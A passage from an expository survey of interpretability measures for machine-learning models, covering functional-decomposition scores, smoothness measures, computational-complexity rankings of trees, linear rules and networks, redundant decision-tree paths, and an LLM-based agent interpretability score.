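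MECⱼ = K + (number of sloping segments) − 1.

A straight line therefore scores 1, and a staircase with four flat steps scores 3. The model's MEC is the average of these scores over all features, weighted by the variance of each curve, so features with more influence on the predictions count for more.

### The majority vote and the choice of output

Suppose all eight inputs to the majority vote are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 in half of all cases and otherwise has no effect, so the average effect is 1/2 and the curve for x₁ runs from −1/4 to 1/4. The other two curves are the same. With s yes votes, the constant and the curves add up to s/2 − 1/4, which gives −1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The majority outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the curves miss by 1/4 every time. Since every output is 1/2 away from the average,

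IAS = (1/16) / (1/4) = 1/4.

The tree, the linear rule and the network all have an NF of 3 and an MEC of 1. The MEC is 1 because each curve has only two points.

The linear rule's IAS improves to 0 if the analyst scores the sum s before the rule compares it with 2, because the sum has no interactions. A logistic model makes the same decisions if it computes the total 2s − 3, converts it to a probability and answers "yes" above 50%. The table shows how the logistic model's IAS depends on which output the analyst scores.

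| Output scored | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | IAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2s − 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Yes/no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

None of these choices is clearly wrong. Molnar and colleagues allow f to be any classification score, and Apley's curves for a boosted ensemble of 6,000 trees that predicted people's incomes described the log-odds, which correspond to the total in the table. But the choice can decide which model class scores better. If an analyst scores the total of a logistic model and the yes/no answer of a tree, the logistic model gets an IAS of 0 however many features it has, while the tree is penalized for its threshold.

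### Results on real data

Molnar and colleagues computed the measures for seven kinds of model on four datasets. All four tasks had numerical outputs, so they didn't have to choose an output. The table shows the results for two of the tasks, predicting a property of superconductors from 81 features and a property of abalone, a shellfish, from eight. The error is the mean squared error.

| Model | Error, superconductors | NF | IAS | MEC | Error, abalone | NF | IAS | MEC |
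|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 8 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Regularized linear model | 351.1 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Boosted GAM | 360.3 | 14 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Larger tree | 325.0 | 8 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| Support vector machine | 256.0 | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
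| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

Linear models and GAMs do best on interaction strength (IAS) because they are sums of curves by construction. Small trees do surprisingly badly. On the superconductor data, the depth-2 tree has at most three tests and four leaves, yet its IAS is almost as high as a random forest's. On the abalone data, it has the worst main effect complexity (MEC) of any model, 3.0 compared with 1.0 for the support vector machine.

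The abalone tree uses only one feature, so its predictions form a staircase with at most four steps, and four flat steps score exactly 3. A reader could memorize the whole model in a minute. The support vector machine's curves are nearly straight, but there are eight of them, and they don't account for 12% of the variation in its predictions. With only one feature, the tree can't have interactions, so its IAS of 0.02 is probably an error from estimating the curves on a grid of intervals.

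Small trees also score badly on IAS because rules with "and" are interactions. If a doctor treats only patients who have both a fever and a cough, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the IAS is 1/3. This is higher than for the majority vote, although few rules are easier to understand. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure, including whether it can be written as a tree, and that both IAS and MEC can be large for short trees. They also note that IAS doesn't distinguish interactions between two features from those among many, and that MEC doesn't account for the simplicity of a seasonal pattern.

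"Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability" suggests that one might prefer the support vector machine to the random forest on the abalone data, because it has the same error but lower main effect complexity (MEC) and interaction strength (IAS). This is a sensible use of the measures, since neither model has a readable form. But the ordinary linear model has only a slightly higher error, and its eight weights and constant describe it completely.

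### A search that produced 27 models

Because the measures apply to any model class, a computer can search across classes for models that are both accurate and simple. Molnar and colleagues ran such a search on data about 4,870 white wines, predicting quality on a scale from 0 to 10 from 11 chemical properties. Over 500 iterations, the search tried trees, support vector machines, linear models, boosted trees, boosted GAMs and random forests, aiming to minimize NF, MEC, IAS and the average prediction error together. It kept 27 models. For each of them, any other model it tried that did better on one of these four measures did worse on another. The paper describes four of the 27.

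| Model | Average error | NF | IAS | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 boosted trees, maximum depth 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| 98 boosted trees, maximum depth 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single tree, maximum depth 14 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

These measures can identify a simple function in a model with many parts, which a count of parts can't do. Support vector machines have a reputation for being opaque, and this one may use thousands of stored wines to make a prediction. But its IAS of 0 and MEC of 1 mean that its function is almost exactly a weighted sum of the 11 properties, so a short formula could replace it and give nearly the same predictions.

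The two models with an IAS of 0.20 show the opposite. One is a single tree that uses four features, and the other is a sum of 98 trees with up to 784 leaves in total. The other two measures favour the single tree here, but a reader can't tell from the scores that only one of the models has a diagram.

The search leaves the user to choose among the 27 models. This avoids having to decide how many interactions are as bad as one complicated curve, which Räz thinks may have no general answer. The average error was 0.41 for the most accurate model and 0.58 for the support vector machine, so simplicity meant a real loss of accuracy on this task.

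### Evidence from people about curves

Molnar and colleagues didn't test their measures on people, but two other groups have tested similar counts for the plots of GAMs. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) divides each curve into "visual chunks" wherever it changes from rising to falling or back. It then adds up the chunks over all the plots, with separate weights for straight lines and bars. The weights were estimated from how long people took to read explanations. MEC averages over features instead, so the linear model with 81 features has an MEC of 1, and so would a linear model with two, although the first takes far longer to read. MEC is therefore meaningful only when reported with NF.

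In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that plots of single curves required. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings of 144 plots. This is strong evidence that people find wiggly curves more demanding. However, the researchers excluded 26 other people who made at least one mistake in a test of reading line graphs. They also removed all context from the plots, and ratings of effort don't show whether people understood the plots.

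Kinks are also different from what MEC counts. A staircase that rises in four steps has no kinks, while a line that rises and then falls has one, yet both have an MEC of 3. The ratings therefore support the general idea behind MEC more than its formula, and they provide little evidence about how to compare a staircase from a tree with a smooth curve from a neural network.

### A smoothness measure that gives trees an infinite score

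Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, treats a different property of the function, geometric simplicity, as a form of interpretability and measures it with Radon total variation. For a function of one input that is flat at both ends, this is the total change in slope. If the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over an interval of width w, the slope goes from 0 to 1/w and back to 0, a total change of 2/w. The total is 2 when w is 1 and 200 when w is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the rise approaches a jump. For functions of several inputs, the measure combines changes like these over all directions.

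Kumar proves that a hard-edged decision tree has infinite Radon total variation, however few leaves it has. Any finite relu network with one hidden layer has a finite value. This reverses the usual ranking because Radon total variation measures how hard a function is for one-hidden-layer relu networks to represent. It equals the smallest total weight with which such a network, given unlimited width, can represent the function, and these networks can't represent a jump with limited weights. A measure based on the number of leaves needed to represent a function would be just as biased against smooth functions.

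The majority example shows that this measure has little to do with how easy a model is to read. As the sum s increases, the network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between s = 1 and s = 2, so its slope changes by a total of 2. The linear rule jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 2, so its total slope change is infinite. The two models agree on all eight possible combinations of votes, and their scores differ only because the measure includes fractional votes, which nobody can cast.

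Smoothing the tree's edges doesn't necessarily help. Replacing each jump with a short ramp makes the value finite when there is one input, but the value generally stays infinite when the tree tests two or more. Replacing the jumps with logistic curves also fails for trees with at least two splits. Blurring the whole function with a bell-shaped filter gives a finite value, but Kumar's upper bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With a blur of width 0.1, each extra input multiplies the bound by about 38 if the volume of the "yes" region stays the same.

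Kumar also shows that the problem disappears if only the final decisions matter. Suppose a tree answers "yes" inside a box, such as ages 40 to 60 and blood pressures 120 to 140. A smooth function can equal 1 inside the box and fall gradually outside it. Answering "yes" when this function is at least 1 gives exactly the tree's decisions, but the function's Radon total variation is finite. As with IAS, the score depends on whether the analyst measures the model before or after the final threshold.

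Kumar trained networks of different widths to recognize a box in five dimensions. The reported complexity rose from 24.1 with 8 hidden units to 374.8 with 256. Kumar approximated complexity as half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constants, so the score still depends on the network's written form. The majority network has eight weights of 1 or −1, so it scores 4. If a designer multiplies the weights and constants going into its hidden units by 10 and divides the weights coming out by 10, every output stays the same, but the score rises to about 300. Training with a penalty on large weights discourages such imbalances, but a designer could still lower an unbalanced network's score by rescaling it.

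### Simple scores for models built on learned features

Designers can still game measures of the function by changing what counts as the model's input, just as they could game a count of parts by adding the precomputed majority vote m. If a designer presents the majority network's two hidden units, relu(s − 1) and relu(s − 2), as the features, the rest of the network is a linear model with two features, an IAS of 0 and an MEC of 1. Scored on the original inputs, the same network has three features and an IAS of 1/4.

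The same trick works for much larger networks. The last layer of a typical neural network computes a weighted sum of the units before it. A company could freeze a network with millions of weights, use its last 20 hidden units as features, and fit a linear model to them. With those units as inputs, the model would have at most 20 features and no interactions, and each feature's effect would be a straight line. Fitting linear models to learned features is also a common and effective method.

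Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, score the features of a model instead of its weights, which might seem to solve this problem. They distinguish the complexity of a model from that of the function it computes, because a complex model can produce a simple function, for example if all its weights are zero. Their measure asks how different the feature vectors of two randomly chosen inputs are:

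complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the two feature vectors).

If the vectors are nearly parallel, the model can't treat the two inputs very differently. For a decision tree, the measure is the chance that two random inputs end in different leaves. The majority tree scores 0.81, and a linear model whose features are the three votes and a constant scores 0.47, so the measure separates models that get identical scores on the three functional measures.

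But the measure doesn't detect precomputed features. If the only features are a constant and the precomputed vote m, the score falls to 0.25, because m counts as simple when it takes only two values, no matter how much calculation goes into it. When a neural network is trained as part of the model, Allerbo and Schön include its changing features in the score. They found that the measured complexity of networks trained on images eventually fell as the number of hidden units grew, so complexity can fall while the number of connections rises. But once the network is frozen and relabelled as preprocessing, only its outputs affect the score.

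A regulator could require every model to be scored from the original record, which would give the linear model on 20 learned features the same scores as the full network. But this would penalize features that help the reader, as would counting every definition down to the original inputs. With photographs, even a model that applies a clear rule to recognizable objects would be scored as having thousands of features and strong interactions.

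### Details that averages hide

The 5% tolerance in MEC can also be gamed. Suppose a curve follows a straight line from 0 to 1 over the range of a feature, but with 20 waves that go 0.09 above and below the line, and the cases are spread evenly over the range. A straight line explains just over 95% of the curve's variance, so the curve scores 1, the same as the line. The curve has 40 peaks and troughs, and anyone who relied on the straight line would often be wrong about whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

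The tolerance can also hide large errors in rare cases. If the approximation is perfect for 99% of cases, it can be wrong by 2.2 standard deviations of the curve for the remaining 1% and still pass. In a medical model, those might be the oldest patients. Weighting by variance has a similar effect across features. A curve that scores 21 but accounts for 2% of the total variance raises the MEC of an otherwise linear model only from 1 to 1.4. Molnar and colleagues found tolerances between 1% and 10% visually reasonable and leave the choice to the user. Reporting the largest gap between each curve and its approximation would expose both problems.

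IAS depends on which cases the analyst includes. One of Apley's examples is the product x₁x₂, where both inputs follow a standard bell curve and have correlation r. By the definition of ALE, each main effect is r(x² − 1)/2 (Apley's paper omits the division by 2), which leads to

IAS = (1 − r²)² / (1 + r²).

The same function has an IAS of 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.02 when their correlation is 0.9. In the first case the curves explain nothing, while in the second the model looks almost free of interactions. The low score is accurate for data like the analyst's, but it may not hold for a new population in which the two inputs are less correlated. A vendor could exploit this by choosing test data with highly correlated inputs.

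Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) later replaced the averages with stricter counts in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They measure the share of features that a model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is not monotone, meaning that increasing the feature sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the prediction. A small interaction counts as much as a large one, and none is ignored for falling below a tolerance. All three feature pairs in the majority vote interact, so it gets the worst possible score for interactions.

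The third count also depends on more than the learned function. Testing whether an effect is monotone everywhere is difficult, so Schneider and colleagues rely on whether the training procedure was set to make it monotone. They add that a model with low values on all three counts can still be complex and need not be interpretable by itself, although they expect it to be much easier to explain.

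## How hard it is to answer questions about a model

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. The answer depends only on the function the model computes, so it is the same for a decision tree and a neural network that agree on every input. But the difficulty of finding the answer can depend heavily on the model's form. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this difficulty to compare model classes. It proposes that one class is more interpretable than another for a given question if a computer can answer the question more easily for models in the first class.

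### Four questions about one prediction

Barceló and colleagues consider models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Their example is a journal that uses such a model to accept or reject papers. They study four questions:

- Smallest change: can we flip the output by changing at most k inputs? An author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- Smallest sufficient reason: do k or fewer of the input values fix the output, whatever the other inputs are? The model might reject every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
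- Checking a sufficient reason: does a given set of input values fix the output?
- Counting completions: if we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1? An author might learn that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

Suppose all three inputs to the majority vote are 1. Flipping the output takes at least two changed votes, because changing one still leaves a majority of 1s. Any two votes form a sufficient reason, but a single vote doesn't, because the other two could outvote it. There are therefore three smallest sufficient reasons. If the votes are 1, 1 and 0, changing either of the first two flips the output, and those two form the only smallest sufficient reason. To count completions, suppose we fix x₁ at 1. The other two votes can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all but 00 give a majority of 1s, so the count is 3 out of 4.

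Anyone can find these answers for a model with three inputs by checking all eight cases. But 50 inputs give about a quadrillion cases, so a computer needs a shortcut. Whether one exists depends on the form of the model.

### P, NP and harder classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size, which here means the size of the model. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube.

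NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes very long. The smallest-change problem, which asks whether changing at most a given number of inputs can change the output, is in NP because checking a proposed change only requires running the model once more. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Another class, coNP, contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For instance, to show that some inputs are not a sufficient reason for the output, it is enough to give one way of filling in the other inputs that changes the output.

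The class above NP, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems for which checking a proposed solution may be as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. If someone proposes a small sufficient reason for a large network's output, a computer still has to check that no way of filling in the remaining inputs changes that output. Finally, #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a logical formula has. Complexity theorists widely believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

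Barceló and colleagues call class A strictly more interpretable than class B for a question if

- the question belongs to a complexity class K₁ for models in A,
- it is at least as hard as every problem in K₂ for models in B, and
- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

The last condition relies on standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

### Trees and linear rules against networks

Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks with linear rules and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a tree whose branches may rejoin, like the six-node version of the majority tree. No path in these diagrams tests the same input twice. "Complete" in the table means the problem is among the hardest in its class.

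| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks, and the same is true of linear rules except for counting. This supports the popular ranking of both classes above neural networks. Neither class ranks above the other on every question, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear rules and counting is easier for diagrams. The first of these is the only question that is hard for diagrams, and it is also hard for ordinary decision trees.

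For a linear rule, a computer can find the smallest change that alters the output by flipping inputs in order of how far each flip moves the total towards the threshold. In the rule 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4, setting all inputs to 1 gives a total of 9. Flipping x₁ lowers the total to 4, which still meets the threshold, and flipping x₂ as well lowers it to 1, so the smallest change is two inputs. The same ordering gives the smallest sufficient reason. If x₁ stays at 1, the total is at least 5 whatever the other inputs are, so x₁ = 1 is sufficient by itself.

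For a tree, the computer starts at the leaves and works upwards, recording at each node the fewest changes to the input needed to reach a leaf with the opposite output. At each branching node, it adds 1 to the number for the branch that the input doesn't follow, then keeps the lower of the two numbers. When all three votes are 1, both x₃ nodes in the majority tree get a 1. The x₂ node that the input reaches gets a 2, and the other x₂ node gets a 1. At the top, the computer compares 2 with 1 + 1, so the answer is 2. It visits each node once, so the work is proportional to the size of the tree.

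Networks probably allow no such shortcut, because they can imitate any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Barceló and colleagues use this to turn vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. An example of vertex cover is placing as few guards as possible on a town's street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. We can build a network that has one input per corner and outputs 1 when every street has a guard. With no guards, it outputs 0. The fewest inputs we can change to flip this output is the fewest guards the town needs, so a fast method for finding smallest changes in networks would also solve vertex cover quickly.

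If the town has three streets that form a triangle, the network has to compute "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃)", which is the majority vote. The town needs two guards, just as two votes must change to turn 0, 0, 0 into a majority of 1s.

Counting is hard for linear rules only when the weights have many digits, so the advantage of trees is smaller than it appears in the table. With 50 inputs and whole-number weights from 1 to 100, the total can't exceed 5,000. A computer can take the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total so far, using only about 250,000 entries. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a computer can quickly approximate the count for any linear rule, however many digits its weights have. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks.

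### Shallow and deep networks

These complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already as hard as the table shows when a network has only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as small. In the smallest-change question, that part is k, the number of inputs we may flip.

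Two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time to solve, even when k is small. A computer can decide whether k guards are enough in about 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the street map, or about a million steps for k = 10 and n = 1,000. Another NP-complete problem is to find k corners that all have direct streets to one another. Complexity theorists believe that no method can solve this problem in a number of steps where the power of n stays fixed as k grows.

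Barceló and colleagues rank such problems on an existing scale of difficulty, whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made entirely of majority votes. They prove that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, finding the smallest change is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. This puts the problem at level 10 or below for six-layer networks (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If the levels differ in difficulty, six-layer networks are strictly more interpretable than 36-layer ones for this question.

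This agrees with the common view that depth makes networks harder to understand, but the result is too coarse to separate 6 layers from 12, because the bounds for those depths overlap. It also covers only networks whose weights have few digits compared with the number of units.

### Combining models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applied the same definition to ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote. The table combines its results with earlier ones.

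| Question | One tree | Fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | One linear rule | Several linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete (two are enough) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (five are enough) |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete (two are enough) |
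| Counting completions | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about large ensembles of trees or linear rules are therefore as hard to answer as questions about neural networks. Combining networks doesn't increase the difficulty, because an ensemble of networks is itself a network.

Combining only two linear rules is enough to make two of the questions hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Suppose one rule outputs yes when the chosen numbers add up to at least 100, the other outputs yes when they add up to at most 100, and the ensemble outputs yes only if both rules do. Each rule is easy to analyse alone. But to find an input for which the ensemble outputs yes, we have to find numbers that add up to exactly 100, which is the subset-sum problem and therefore NP-complete.

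This result also depends on long weights. For two rules with 50 inputs and weights from 1 to 100, a computer can keep a record of every pair of totals, because there are only about 25 million. A pair of linear rules with short weights is therefore much less of a problem than it appears from the table. For large ensembles, though, Bassan and colleagues prove that counting completions stays #P-hard even when the weights are short.

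All the questions also stay hard when each tree or linear rule in the ensemble is below some fixed size, as long as the ensemble can include any number of them. Limiting the number of trees makes the questions easier. An input leads to one leaf in each tree, so a computer can go through the possible combinations of leaves, and k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million, while 100 trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁹⁰.

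Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than many shallow ones, and they obtained similar results for exact SHAP values. This is useful advice for someone who wants exact answers from a program, but it doesn't follow that people find three trees with 100 leaves easier to read than a larger number of small ones.

### Conditions that a prediction doesn't need

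The path that an input follows through a decision tree can be read as an explanation of the output, but *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) argues that paths often include conditions that the prediction doesn't need. Four of the six paths in the majority tree include such conditions.

| Path | Output | Sufficient reason | Unneeded condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | – |
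| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | x₁ = 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | – |

The unneeded condition is always the vote that lost. Every tree for the majority vote has this problem, because it has to test two votes before the third. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result and makes one of them unnecessary.

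*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proves that paths can be arbitrarily longer than necessary, using the function that outputs 1 when at least one of m inputs is 1. If the first input the tree tests is 1, the output is 1. If it is 0, the tree still has to check the remaining inputs in the same way. Every tree for this function therefore has a path on which the first m − 1 inputs tested are 0 and the last is 1. That path has m conditions, but the last one is enough to determine the output. If a doctor refers anyone who has at least one of 20 symptoms, a patient with only the last symptom tested gets an explanation with 20 conditions, 19 of them about symptoms the patient doesn't have. The paper warns that unneeded conditions could keep a doctor from focusing on the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

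Izza and colleagues measured how common such paths are by training trees on dozens of public datasets. They used two programs: Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of 6, and ITI, which built deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one unneeded condition. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The share of real cases could be higher or lower, because the input percentages count every combination of values equally, including those that rarely or never occur.

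A decision tree can have unneeded conditions even when it comes from a search for the best possible small tree. One such search, which Rudin helped develop, produced a tree with eight paths for classifying tic-tac-toe positions, and six of those paths have unneeded conditions. One of the six requires no x in the centre, top left or bottom left, then an x in both the bottom right and the top right. The last two conditions already guarantee the output, so the first three are unneeded. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* also lists 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, each with at least one such path.

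The largest differences come from deep trees, but some are exaggerated because a path can test the same feature more than once, while the explanation counts each feature only once. On the Adult census data, one path has 16 tests, but five features are enough to explain the output. Adult has only 12 features in this experiment, so the path must test some of them more than once.

The share of paths with unneeded conditions would also be a poor score for readability. ITI's 15-node tree for heart disease has unneeded conditions in 87% of its paths, while its 4,857-node tree for recognizing letters has them in 6%. Most people would still find the heart disease tree much easier to read.

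### Removing the unneeded conditions

A simple algorithm can shorten a path by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the input could now reach a leaf with a different output. If so, it puts the condition back. On the path x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 in the majority tree, it can drop x₁ = 0 because the other two conditions still rule out every leaf that outputs 0. If it then drops x₂ = 1, the input could reach the leaf for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, so it puts that condition back. It keeps x₃ = 1 for a similar reason, which leaves the sufficient reason x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1.

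Removing the unneeded conditions from a path takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. For an Interpretable AI tree, this took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for training. For the deeper ITI trees, it took 0.29 seconds.

The result is irreducible, meaning that no condition can be removed, but it isn't always the shortest. Izza and colleagues give an example of an input with two irreducible sufficient reasons, one with two conditions and one with three. For trees, finding an irreducible reason is in P, while finding the smallest is NP-complete. In practice, a fast method is probably worth using even if its explanation has one condition too many.

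With the algorithm, much of the objection becomes an argument for trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* concludes that trees deserve their reputation because a computer can quickly find rigorous explanations for them, not because their paths are short. Barceló and colleagues found the same kind of advantage. A designer could also show the shortened reason beside the tree.

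The objection also depends on shorter explanations being easier to understand, which Izza and colleagues didn't test on people. A full path is easier to check, because the reader only has to follow the tree from top to bottom. To confirm that x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 are sufficient, the reader has to look at both branches below x₁. In a tree with thousands of nodes, there could be too many branches to check by hand, and the reader would have to trust the program that found the shorter explanation.

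The problem affects only explanations of why the model gave an output. Someone who asks why it didn't give a different one needs to know which input values would have to change. A computer can find all the irreducible answers by comparing the input with each path that leads to another output, and there are at most as many answers as such paths.

### A million nodes and the same standing

A complexity class describes how the work of answering a question grows in the worst case as models get larger, so it can rank model classes but not fitted models. A tree with a million nodes gets the same rank as a tree with five. Lipton's point that every class includes models too large to follow therefore applies here too. For the million-node tree, a computer could find the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the decision in well under a minute, and the applicant might be satisfied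 with that answer, but nobody could understand the tree by reading it.

Designers can exploit this measure by rewriting a network as a decision tree. Any network with 20 yes/no inputs has an equivalent tree that tests every input on every path and has 1,048,576 leaves. Finding the smallest input change that flips the output is NP-complete for networks and in P for trees, so the rewritten model counts as more interpretable. But the method for trees has to visit every node, which is little better than running the original network on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. The problem is in an easier class only because the work is measured relative to the size of the model, and the tree is enormous.

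The ranking can be unfair to small networks for the same reason. The majority network belongs to the class with the worst results, but a person can answer all four questions about it in a few minutes.

Large networks may also be easier to question than their class suggests. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) warns against treating NP-hard problems as unsolvable in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, can take exponential time in the worst case but rarely does. Programs for solving NP-complete problems in logic have improved greatly over the past two decades. Barceló and colleagues themselves suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine how hard it is to interpret in practice.

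Another difficulty is that the approach measures how hard questions are for computers, not people. A computer can predict a single output by running the model, which takes polynomial time for trees, linear rules and networks alike. The approach therefore finds no difference between these model classes on the simulation task, although the people in Slack and colleagues' experiment did much better with trees than with networks. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and popular beliefs, and don't claim to have found the right definition.

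Small changes to the questions also change how trees and linear rules rank. Each has exactly one hard entry in the first table. The one for trees disappears if we accept an irreducible sufficient reason instead of the smallest one, and the one for linear rules disappears if we accept an approximate count. But relaxing a question can also make it harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that if a sufficient reason only has to fix the output with high probability, finding even an irreducible one is NP-hard for trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, a 2025 analysis of trees and rule-based models, also found that some kinds of explanation are impractical to compute, while others are fast to compute under the right conditions.

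A vendor could use this freedom to make a product look good. A vendor of trees could leave out the smallest sufficient reason, a vendor of linear rules could leave out counting, and each could then report that every question about its models is easy. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the questions before seeing the models. The buyer could also learn about a particular model, rather than its class, by timing a program as it answers those questions for real cases and checking whether the answers are short enough to use.

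## Scoring any model by whether a language model can read it

The algorithms that answer questions about trees and networks have full access to the model. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, ask a language model similar questions but show it only a printed description of the fitted model. The fitted model's score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly. The score requires no human participants and, unlike tree depth or the number of weights, can be calculated for any model class.

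AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks, increasingly choose and interpret statistical models. Singh and colleagues wanted statistical models that these agents can read, so they call their measure the agent interpretability score, and it is not meant to measure what people understand.

### From synthetic data to a graded answer

Each test has four steps:

1. Generate synthetic data from a known formula.
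2. Fit the model to the data.
3. Print the fitted model as text, which serves as its display.
4. Give a language model only this text and a question, and mark the answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for numerical error.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, a linear model whose training discourages large weights. The data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. The fitted model prints as

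y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01,

along with some details of the training. One question asks for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. The reader has to calculate 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97.

The language model passed three of the four tests in the illustration. It failed the one that required working backwards to find which input would make the equation predict 8.50. Singh and colleagues point out that the equation contains everything needed to find the answer but doesn't make it easy, whereas a tree shows its possible outputs at the leaves.

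In this example, the paper reports that the model predicts 8.50 when x₀ is 2.18 and the other features are 0, but the printed equation gives 6.51 for that input. It gives about 8.48 if x₁ is 1, so the paper probably misstates x₁. If the test itself contained this mistake, a correct answer from the language model could have been marked wrong.

### Six kinds of question

The researchers used 43 of the 200 tests as a development set while designing new models, and held out the other 157.

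| Kind of question | What the reader has to do | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Say which features matter, and in which direction | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | Predict the output for a given input | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Say how the output changes when inputs change | 6 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Find an input that gives a certain output | 2 | 26 |
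| Structural understanding | Describe the model as a whole, such as whether ten operations are enough to compute it | 2 | 26 |
| Complex function simulation | Predict outputs for models fitted to nonlinear data | 10 | 27 |

Most of these are forms of simulatability, and the first also covers the question Bell and colleagues asked school and real estate workers about the most important feature. Together they test more skills than most experiments on people, which usually test one or two.

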